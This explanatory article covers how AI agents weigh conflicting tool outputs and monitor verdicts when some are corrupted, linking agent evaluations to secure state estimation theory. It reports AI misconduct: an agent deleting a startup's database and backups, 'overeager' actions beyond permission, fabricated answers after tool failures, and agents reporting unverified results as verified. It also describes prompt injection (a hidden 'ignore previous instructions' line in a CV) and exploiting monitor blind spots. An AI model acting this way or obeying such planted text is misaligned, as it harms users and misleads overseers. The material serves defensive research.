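# How AI agents can combine conflicting tools and monitors when some are corrupted

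## What can go wrong when an agent combines several sources of information?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command line. The model chooses a call, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing again. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that runs tools "in a loop to achieve a goal". According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a bare language model returns one response to one prompt, while an agent reasons over each result to decide its next step. A wrong result early in the loop can therefore affect every later step.

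An agent cannot directly observe the facts it acts on, such as whether a payment went through or a file still exists. It has only evidence about them. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation at each step, such as a tool's output, and chooses an action based on its history of observations.

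The agent's evidence, here called "signals", comes in three kinds: tool outputs, monitors' verdicts and the agent's own judgment. A monitor is a model, a rule engine or a person that checks a proposed action and approves or rejects it. The agent's judgment is the conclusion its model reaches by reasoning over what it has read. It counts as a signal, even though it may seem to be where signals are combined, because it can be wrong in the same ways as the others.

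Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in commercial use. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user before each risky command, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second language model takes over the approvals. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a bad command, and removes tool outputs so that any hostile text in them cannot reach the monitor.

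### A backup to delete

Suppose a company has copied a backup of 1,000,000 records to new storage. It asks an agent to delete the old backup once the new copy is complete. The agent needs to know whether the new copy holds every record, and six signals are relevant to that question.

- Three tools each return a record count for the new copy. One queries the copy itself, one reads the storage service's inventory, and one reads the migration log, a file in which the copying program noted its progress.
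- Two monitors check the proposed deletion. One is a rule engine that approves only if the migration log marks the job as finished. The other is a language model that reads the user's request, the proposed command and a file listing of the new copy.
- The agent makes its own check by opening the new copy and reading a sample of records.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, and all its volume-level backups in a single request to the hosting provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. No monitor checked the agent's decision before the deletion. The founder, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the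 provider didn't ask for confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

### Four ways a signal goes wrong

An honest error involves no adversary. For example, the storage inventory may refresh only once a night and return yesterday's count. The agent may also misjudge what it is looking at, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic separately lists "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user allowed, for instance by deleting something it judged to be in the way.

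When a record is false, the tool works as designed but reads wrong information. The copying program may have written "1,000,000" to the log and then crashed, or somebody may have edited the log. Interpreting the record more accurately does not help. An agent can interpret its inputs accurately and still be "fully corrupt", as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan put it in their 2025 essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security.

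A planted instruction is text inside a tool's output that the model treats as a command. Security researchers call the attack prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's CV-scoring system in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. The attack works because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between data and instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. Developers cannot simply forbid instructions in tool outputs, because agents need some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a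 tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design.

In the backup example, the migration log might contain a planted line with a claim that an administrator has already verified the copy and an instruction for the agent to skip its own check. Unlike a false count, a planted instruction can corrupt the agent's judgment as well as the tool that returns it.

Finally, an attacker may control an entire tool or monitor, or the connection that carries its answers. The attacker can let correct values through for months before sending a single false one, or choose a false value that fits what the other signals show.

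These cases often look alike to the agent receiving the signals. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language models that answer questions together. It distinguishes "faulty" members, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from "adversarial" ones, which can behave in any way, and assumes that the reliable members cannot tell the two apart. The cautious approach is to plan for the worst of the four cases and call a signal corrupted if it could take any value, whatever the cause.

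### Why averaging fails

The usual remedy for unreliable measurements is to average many of them. This works when the errors are independent and unbiased. The typical error of the average of n tools then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so nine tools that are each off by about 3,000 records give an average that is off by about 1,000.

Suppose the new copy holds only 940,000 records and an attacker controls one of the n tools. To raise the average to 1,000,000, the attacker adds n × 60,000 to the true count, which gives a false reading of 1,120,000 with three tools and 6,940,000 with a hundred. Adding tools only means the attacker has to report a larger number. A range check would reject both readings, but the protection would then come from the check, not the averaging. A false reading of 1,000,000 would pass the check and, with three tools, still raise the average from 940,000 to 960,000.

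Control engineers ran into the same difficulty. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) find that each standard method relies on an assumption an attacker can violate. Robust control assumes that disturbances are natural and bounded. Stochastic control assumes that they follow a known probability distribution. Classical fault detection uses a separate test for each way the system can fail, and the number of ways grows very quickly when any subset of sensors may be corrupted. With 20 sensors, there are 15,504 possible sets of 5 corrupted ones.

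### The comparison with sensors

Their alternative became known as secure state estimation, which means recovering the state of a system when an attacker controls an unknown subset of its sensors. The state might be the temperatures in a chemical plant or the flows in a water network. Fawzi and colleagues model each reading as the true measurement plus an error, which is zero for an untouched sensor and can have any size or pattern for an attacked one. They assume that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors and that these stay the same during the estimation. If the limit is low enough for the system, the state can still be recovered exactly. For an agent, the sensors correspond to its signals, the state to the fact it needs, and the estimator, the program that computes the state from the readings, to whatever combines the signals.

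Three older fields can help here, namely control theory, distributed computing and robust statistics. Distributed computing studies groups of computers that must work together although some have failed. Its classic statement is *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals around an enemy city who exchange reports by messenger, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". Each general combines the reports by a fixed method, such as a majority vote, chosen so that a few traitors cannot bring about a bad plan. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring all loyal generals to reach the same decision even when a traitor tells them different things. That requirement applies to a network of agents but not to a single agent that makes its decisions in one place. Robust statistics studies how to estimate a quantity when some of the data points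 may be arbitrarily wrong.

Researchers are still testing how far any of this applies to language models. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper proposing research, argues that control theory should be central to keeping AI systems to their intended goals. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, because the classical theory assumes deterministic, verifiable components, whereas language models are random and opaque, and deteriorate gradually.

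This objection is weak when applied to corrupted components, since the theory already allows a traitor to behave in any way, gradual or random. It has more force against the honest ones, because an honest language model can be wrong, whereas a loyal general carries out his algorithm correctly. Lee and colleagues therefore count unreliable models as corrupted from the start. Their main experiment used four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary that claimed full confidence in its wrong answers, with the assumed limit on corrupted agents set at three. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, an earlier method that relies on each sender's stated confidence cut average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. Under their own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to three that score below its own, and accuracy held at 69.5%. The sample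 is small, but the result suggests that the old ideas can be adapted if the allowance for corruption is larger.

Two other objections are harder to meet. First, the survey also notes that the number of compromised agents can grow during operation as an infection spreads, and a guarantee that assumes a fixed maximum no longer holds once the number exceeds it. Second, a machine's state changes according to known physical laws, so the estimator can check readings from different moments against one another, but text follows no such laws. As Schneier on Security puts it, "semantic observations have no physics". A record count must at least be arithmetically consistent, but no similar constraint applies to a paragraph assuring the agent that the migration went well.

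### Safe rules and live rules

Let n be the number of signals and f the largest number of them assumed to be corrupted. In the backup example, n is 6, or 3 if the agent is combining only the three counts. The designer chooses f rather than measuring it, and every guarantee holds only if at most f signals are actually corrupted. Because f counts corrupted signals rather than attackers, it must be at least 2 to cover a single false entry in the migration log, which misleads both the tool that reads the log and the rule engine that relies on it.

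An aggregation rule is the fixed procedure that turns the signals into one estimate or decision. For example, the rule could be to take the middle of the three counts and delete the old backup only if that count is 1,000,000, both monitors approve, and the agent's own check finds nothing missing. The combiner is whatever carries out the rule. It can be a few lines of ordinary code or the agent's language model, which gives an attacker one more thing to corrupt.

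In the example, the bad action is deleting the old backup while the new copy is incomplete, and the good action is deleting it when the copy is complete. As long as at most f signals are corrupted, a safe rule never allows the bad action and a live rule never blocks the good one. Both terms come from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" never happens and a liveness property as one under which some "good thing" eventually does. Liveness is stricter for aggregation rules because it applies to each decision, so blocking the good action counts as a failure even if a later attempt might succeed.

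Safety alone is easy to get. The rule "always refuse" is safe for every f up to 6, because it keeps the old backup whatever the attacker makes the signals show. It is also useless, because the company asked for the deletion and would have to pay for the storage forever. The newsletter Computer Things points out that, in software generally, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The rule "always delete" is live for every f, but it is safe only if the copy happens to be complete.

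Real monitors fall between these extremes, and their designers trade one kind of mistake for the other. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode has two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. People may do much worse. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but their catch rate also fell as they handled more requests, to about 5% after 50 or more.

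These rates are averages, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a check that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves the other 1% to exploit. Each miss makes the monitor a corrupted signal for that decision, and an attacker who can find misses in advance can cause one at will.

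## What do agents do when a tool returns a false result?

Researchers study this question by placing a hidden program between a tool and the language model. The program replaces the tool's true output with a false one, which the model reads as if it were genuine. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early example, gave models a broken calculator that showed no error message. The 2026 experiments use full agents and a wider range of tools. They measure how useful the agent's own judgment is as a signal, particularly whether it stays correct when a tool is wrong.

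Agents handle a failure better when the tool reports it than when the tool returns a plausible but false result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault into each run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. The 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

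Sethi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar split with tools that never returned a usable value. An answer counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the output could not support, or cited a made-up policy as its reason for not answering. No answers were dishonest when the tool's status field read "error", but up to 45.3% were dishonest when it read "ok" above a redacted, stale or truncated value.

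### Compulsory and optional checks

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested whether checking helps by giving 31 mathematics problems to two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. The models were told to use tools rather than calculate by hand. Each model worked through the problems once with correct tool results and once with a single false one. In one problem, the tool returned 156/5 for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3, which is actually 104/3.

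The experiment compared four policies. Under the first, the agent simply solved the problem. Under the second, the software intercepted the agent's first answer and prompted it to check its reasoning and tool use before submitting again. The third let the agent call a fresh copy of the model to review a result, and the fourth let it call a tool that tested the result by a different method, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

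| Policy | Haiku 4.5, one false result | Sonnet 5, one false result | Trials with a check | Correct after a check | Correct without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) | – | – | – |
| Compulsory second look | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
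| Optional different method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

With honest tools and no checking step, both models got every graded answer right. The last three columns pool the two models and split the accuracy with a false result into two parts, how often agents check and how often they succeed when they do:

P(correct) = P(check) × P(correct given a check) + P(no check) × P(correct given no check)

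For the optional reviewer this gives 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353, or about 80%. Checking almost always worked, so the policies differed mainly in how often agents checked. A "check" here means any attempt to verify the result, including repeating the calculation. Agents called the reviewer itself in only 7 of 54 trials, and the different-method tool in 19 of 55. The weakness of an optional check is that the agent must suspect a problem before it looks for one.

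Making the optional checks compulsory might not bring accuracy to 100%, because agents chose when to check and may have done so mainly when the error was easy to see. The samples are also small. A score of 28 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate as low as 87.7%, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools, which will not be true where an agent needs the tool.

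The agents may have recovered without detecting that the result was false. It appeared only once per trial, so an agent that repeated the same call received the true value. Agents did repeat the call in 11 of the 55 trials that required a second look.

Asking a model to check tool results works less well than requiring it to write down a verdict. Kraishan added a line telling two models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, and their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sethi added a sentence requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering, which cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. A required written verdict may be harder for a model to skip than a general request for care, but the tasks also differed. Sethi's was easier because the model only had to notice that a value was unusable, whereas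 Kraishan's agents had to recognize a plausible value as wrong.

### Did the check help, or the second attempt?

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) separated the effect of checking a result from the effect of trying again. Agents answered questions about small data tables. The experimenters altered the tool's output but not the tables, so an agent could always find the correct answer by going back to the rows. In one task, the tool returned the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but paired it with the wrong store, so checking whether the amount was reasonable would not have exposed the error.

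False outputs lowered success on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework around the model. Tao and Yin then tested three ways of giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt. It succeeded on 89% of the tasks with a single attempt, and on all of them when it started again without seeing its first answer. When it checked its first answer against the data, it succeeded on 90%, or 97% with a checklist of common errors. Human graders later scored the retry and the check without the checklist equally on a subset of 20 tasks, so checking may be no worse than retrying, but the experiment provides no evidence that it is better.

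In a further test, second attempts succeeded only when they received true data. Tao and Yin ran the second attempt twice on each of 24 tasks and controlled what data it received. With true data, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. With false data, no retry or review did. They then let the corruption recur at random across 1,572 runs and found 101 in which the agent checked and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned false data.

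An attacker who controls a tool can make it give the same false answer every time, so the perfect scores in tests that required a second look are weak evidence of how models would handle such an attack. A second look helps if the model can check evidence that the attacker has not altered, or can work out the answer on its own.

### Correct answers that hide a failure

An agent can give a correct final answer without having caught the false result. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied this. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

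The agents still gave the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they answered correctly but never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. They both answered correctly and acknowledged the error in only about a third.

An agent that recovers silently may have remembered the answer from training or got it from a later call that returned a true result. The starting runs were all successes, which favours questions that the model finds easy. The 87.5% therefore partly measures how easily the agent could replace the altered output. An agent that behaves the same way will be wrong when it has no other source for the answer. Silent recovery also means that nobody learns the tool needs repair. If an agent ignores a false migration log and rightly keeps the old backup, the next program to read the log may still delete that backup.

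Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases across the conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice evidence that was wrong but fluently written.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how the plausibility of a false answer affects how often models repeat it. They rewrote web search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text, then tested 14 models. When the false answer was a real value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the truth, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 36.9% for invented names and implausible numbers, and 12.6% for answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the German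 chancellor.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

The models' written reasoning shows that they often worked out the right answer, saw that the tool disagreed, and submitted the tool's answer anyway, so simple inattention doesn't explain all of these failures. Yang and colleagues also altered the output of a tool that runs code, and read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where the models adopted the false number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs for one model and 96.0% for the other, and contained the correct number in 73.0% and 64.2%, respectively. Across the search and code experiments, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user.

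The models' internal activity also differs between true and false tool outputs. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open models, recorded just after the tool's first output. The classifiers told true outputs from false ones almost perfectly.

In longer tasks, too, agents can notice evidence of a mistake without acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before its effects showed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of the 68 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, describes an agent that fetched the true value on a second call, then overwrote it in later reasoning.

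More deliberation does not reliably help. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, with ordinary versions from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action but 9.3 points less likely to notice the fault. Both groups recovered about equally often.

### When the agent's judgment can overrule a tool

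*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls it a "tool-memory conflict" when a tool contradicts what the model learned in training. An agent has good reason to overrule the tool when it can recall a stable fact or do a short calculation itself, but in the experiments it often failed to do so. Yang and colleagues report an "override rate", which is how often a model adopted the tool's false value on questions it had answered correctly without the tool. The rate averaged 56.4% for web search and 33.5% for the code tool across the 14 models. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still had rates between 33.3% and 40.0% on a smaller set of search questions.

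Models sometimes adopt false tool results even about facts that don't change. Deferring to a search engine can be sensible when a model's memory may be out of date, but that reason doesn't apply to settled history or arithmetic. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. In arithmetic, six models adopted false calculations 40.2% of the time when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same calculations in a message. The two conditions also differed in which tools the model could use, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that models defer to the tool as a source, regardless of the number it returns.

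Other experiments suggest that the strength of the model's prior belief matters. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that outside evidence helps when the model's belief is weak but can also displace a strong, correct belief. In *ToolGate* (2026), which tested agents that interpret images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That rate is lower than those for search and code, perhaps because the agent could still look at the image.

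On many questions the agent has no answer of its own to fall back on. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given honest search results, no results, and persistently misleading results, scoring from 0 to 100 how closely their answers matched the correct ones. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 65.8 with honest results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones, so it would have done far better to ignore the misleading tool. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 with no results, so ignoring a misleading tool would have gained it almost nothing.

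Whether to delete the backup is a question that a model cannot answer alone, because it cannot recall or deduce how many records the company's new copy holds. The agent can contribute only by gathering new evidence. Reading a sample of records from the new copy, as in the original example, shows only records that arrived. A better check is to pick records at random from the old backup and look each one up in the new copy. If 6% of the records are missing from the new copy, 50 lookups will find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, about 95%, provided that the attacker does not control the lookups.

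The agent's judgment should therefore count as a separate signal only when it rests on information the tool cannot change. If the judgment only follows the tool's output, one false result corrupts both signals, as a false entry in the migration log does.

### The price of distrust

Agents can also reject correct tool results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output. The model sided with its own reasoning in more than half of all conflicts, which meant rejecting a correct result if the tool was right.

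In the experiment by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, the compulsory second look led each model to flag a correct tool output in 1 of 31 problems, or 3.2%. These false alarms did not reduce accuracy, because a false alarm in mathematics only leads to another calculation. The rate matters more where real faults are rare. If a tool is wrong once in a thousand tasks, a 3.2% false alarm rate means about 32 false alarms for each real fault. An agent that refuses to delete the backup whenever there is an alarm will often block a good action, so its rule is not live.

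Prompts that encourage suspicion have a similar drawback. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, the prompt raised the share of wrong answers in which a GPT-5 agent admitted uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%, but the agent's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

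In Yang and colleagues' web search experiment, telling models to compare results with their own knowledge cut the adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with uncorrupted results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided false answer became a correct one, the prompt would improve overall accuracy only when about 30% or more of the searches returned false results. Telling models to resolve conflicts by using tools again worked better. It required extra calls, but it cut adoption to 70.0% and left accuracy with uncorrupted results at 94.2%. However, in the tests with false results, every search related to the question returned the same false answer, so models could find little true evidence by making extra calls.

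## How many corrupted sensors can a state estimator tolerate?

Agents often miss false tool results, so they need enough correct signals to recover the truth without knowing which results are false. Fawzi and colleagues worked out exactly how many correct signals are enough for machines that follow known linear equations.

### The linear model

The model describes a machine by a list of d numbers, called its state x, and follows it in discrete steps. For a vehicle on a straight road, the state is a pair of numbers, its position and its velocity. A known matrix A turns the state at one step into the state at the next:

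x(t+1) = A x(t)

With one-second steps, the vehicle's matrix A adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. A vehicle that starts at 0 m and moves at 10 m/s is at 10 m after one step and 20 m after two. If a controller also changes the speed and its commands are known, the estimator can subtract their effect.

The sensors read the state through a second known matrix, C, which has one row for each of the n sensors:

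y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

A position sensor's row picks out the position, and a velocity sensor's row picks out the velocity. The vector e(t) contains the attacker's changes, which are zero for uncorrupted sensors and can be anything for corrupted ones. As before, at most f sensors are corrupted, and the set of corrupted sensors is unknown but fixed. Uncorrupted readings are exact because the basic model leaves out measurement noise.

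The estimator has to work out the starting state from several steps of readings, and can then calculate the current state because A is known. One uncorrupted position sensor is enough to recover the vehicle's state, since readings of 0 m and then 10 m give both the position and the velocity. A velocity sensor alone can't determine the position however long it runs, because two vehicles moving at 10 m/s, one starting at 0 m and the other at 50 m, produce the same velocity readings.

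### The 2f theorem

An estimator can tell two starting states apart only through sensors whose honest readings would differ between them at some point in time. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the estimator can always recover the state exactly, with up to f sensors corrupted, if and only if every pair of different states differs on more than 2f sensors. Because the model is linear, only the difference z between the two states matters. The condition is therefore that, for every nonzero z, more than 2f sensors have a nonzero entry in at least one of Cz, CAz, CA²z and so on.

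If f sensors can be corrupted, an estimator can't always distinguish two states that differ on only 2f sensors. Suppose states a and b differ on 2f sensors, split into two groups of f. The first group gives the correct readings for state a, and the second gives the correct readings for state b. The remaining sensors give the same readings in either state. The true state could be a, with the second group corrupted, or b, with the first group corrupted. Both cases produce the same data, so no estimator can tell which state is the true one.

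For the other direction, suppose two different states both fit the data, each with at most f corrupted sensors. A sensor that is uncorrupted in both cases gives the correct readings for both states, so the states do not differ on it. They can differ only on sensors that are corrupted in at least one case, and there are at most 2f of those. So if every pair of states differs on more than 2f sensors, only one state can fit the data.

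A state is "plausible" if it is consistent with all the data, assuming at most f signals are corrupted. The theorem gives the condition that guarantees exactly one plausible state.

Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and three velocity sensors, and one of the five may be corrupted. The first position sensor reads 0, 10 and 20 m over three steps, the second reads 50, 60 and 70 m, and all three velocity sensors read 10 m/s. The vehicle could have started at 0 m with the second position sensor corrupted, or at 50 m with the first one corrupted, and the readings fit both possibilities.

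An attacker who controls f sensors can make an estimator confuse two states that would give different readings on 2f sensors. Al-Eryani (2026) explains why in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which applies the theorem to mobile networks. The attacker only has to change f of those readings to match the false state, because the estimator can attribute the other f mismatches to an attack on sensors that are in fact uncorrupted.

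Fawzi and colleagues show that collecting readings for more than d steps, which is two steps for the vehicle, cannot increase the number of corrupted sensors that can be corrected. For example, a constant shift of 50 m stays consistent with the vehicle's motion no matter how many readings are collected. For a similar reason, repeating a call to a corrupted tool did not help the agents in Tao and Yin's experiment.

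### Correction and detection

Engineers call a system observable if honest readings determine its state, and r-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any r sensors. If two states give different readings on only 2f sensors, removing those sensors makes the states indistinguishable. The theorem's condition is therefore the same as 2f-sparse observability, the form most later papers use.

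This form limits f to less than half the number of sensors, n, because removing 2f sensors must leave at least one. The largest possible f is therefore 2 for five or six sensors and 9 for 20. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C reach this limit, meaning that matrices filled with random numbers do so with probability 1. But sensors on real machines often measure only one thing each, which puts many zeros in C and can make the true limit much lower.

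Detecting corruption requires only f-sparse observability. The estimator can raise an alarm whenever no single state fits all the readings. To avoid the alarm, an attacker must make all the readings fit a false state, which is possible only if that state and the true state produce the same readings on every uncorrupted sensor. If the system is f-sparse observable, no such false state exists. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on a condition of this kind, called redundant observability, because it rules out undetectable attacks.

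In the example with position readings of 0 m and 50 m, the estimator can therefore detect that something is wrong but can't identify which sensor is wrong. Stopping at every alarm is safe, but one corrupted sensor can keep the alarm on and the system stopped indefinitely.

A system that is f-sparse observable but not 2f-sparse observable can have several plausible states, but only a limited number, because each choice of f sensors to ignore leaves at most one state that fits the rest. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, proves that the true state is always among these candidates. Liu argues that it can be recovered even when more than half the sensors are corrupted, by looking for a value that several candidates share or that continues to follow the equations of motion. In one of Liu's numerical examples, this works with four of six sensors corrupted.

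The theorem still holds, because the false values in that example were not coordinated. Suppose a vehicle has four position sensors and an attacker shifts two of them by the same 50 m. Two sensors then report each position, and both positions change as a real vehicle's would. Liu gives the conditions under which the methods fail in this way, but considers them very hard for an attacker to meet, since the attacker would have to know the system's matrices and solve for matching values. Coordinating false values against an agent can be much easier because, for example, two corrupted tools only have to return the same false record count.

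### Which sensors count

The number of position sensors limits how many corrupted sensors the vehicle can tolerate. Two states with different velocities produce different readings on all five sensors, because a velocity sensor measures velocity directly and a position sensor reveals it within two steps. Two states with the same velocity but different positions produce different readings only on the position sensors. Correcting f corrupted sensors therefore requires at least 2f + 1 position sensors, and detecting them requires at least f + 1.

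| Five sensors | Corrupted sensors that can be corrected | Corrupted sensors that can be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 position, 3 velocity | 0 | 1 |
| 3 position, 2 velocity | 1 | 2 |
| 4 position, 1 velocity | 1 | 3 |
| 5 position | 2 | 4 |

All four vehicles have n = 5, so the general limit is f = 2, but only the last vehicle reaches it. The useful count is the number of signals that carry information about the fact in question.

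A larger system can tolerate even fewer corrupted sensors. Fawzi and colleagues tested their method on a standard model of an electricity network with 35 sensors. Thirty-four measure power flowing along lines or into and out of connection points, and one measures a generator's rotor angle. The power readings depend only on differences between angles, so without the angle sensor the system is unobservable. If an attacker could corrupt any of the 35 sensors, the network could not tolerate, or even reliably detect, a single corrupted sensor. The simulations therefore assumed that the attacker could not reach the angle sensor.

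In the backup example, the agent can correct only one corrupted signal, although its six signals suggest it could tolerate two. It needs to determine whether the new copy holds 1,000,000 records or, say, 940,000, and it can rely on only the three record counts to differ between these cases. The agent's sample from the new copy would be the same in both cases. The file listing read by one of the monitors might also be the same, if the missing records belong inside files that exist. The rule engine adds nothing because it uses the same migration log as one of the counts.

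By the same reasoning, an estimator can sometimes tolerate more corrupted sensors if it needs only part of the state. Al-Eryani points out that a safety monitor needs only the part that determines whether the machine is safe. For example, a monitor that checks only for speeding needs just the velocity. On the vehicle with two position and three velocity sensors, all five can be used to find the velocity, so the monitor can tolerate two corrupted sensors, though it could tolerate none if it had to find the position.

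Al-Eryani calculated this effect for a simulated ring of six mobile phone cells with eight measurement channels. With one corrupted channel, the estimator could still recover the load on every cell. With two, it could still decide whether one particular cell was overloaded, and with three, it could still judge the total load. When the safety condition covered three alternating cells, the estimator could tolerate only one corrupted channel.

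Trusted sensors help more than extra ones. In the same network, six channels came from phones, which an attacker could own, and the others were counters inside the base stations. When the attacker could not influence three of the counters, the tolerable number of corrupted channels rose from two to six, enough to cover every phone-based channel, because the three trusted counters could determine the state on their own. By contrast, Al-Eryani proves that a monitor whose only evidence is the messages of the agents it monitors tolerates no corruption, because an attacker can reach all of its inputs.

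Designers can also change the machine so that each sensor's readings carry more information about its state. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant with a local controller that has secure access to the true state, while a supervisor elsewhere receives readings over a network open to attack. They prove that the local controller can almost always be designed to let the supervisor tolerate the maximum number of corrupted readings. For the vehicle, the controller could make the speed depend slightly on the position, so that the supervisor could work out the position from velocity readings over time. The vehicle with two position sensors and three velocity sensors would then tolerate two corrupted sensors instead of none. Similarly, the backup's copying program could store running totals in several separate places.

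### The cost of computing the answer

When the theorem's condition holds, the estimator can find the true state by choosing the one that requires the fewest corrupted sensors to explain the readings. This works because the true state requires at most f, while any other state requires more. The search is difficult because in the worst case the estimator has to test every set of sensors that might be corrupted.

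Fawzi and colleagues avoid the search with a method from compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs signals from few measurements by assuming that most of the signals' entries are zero. Their estimator chooses the state that minimizes the total size of the sensors' disagreements with it, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software solves it quickly. When every sensor measures the same number, the estimate is the median of the readings.

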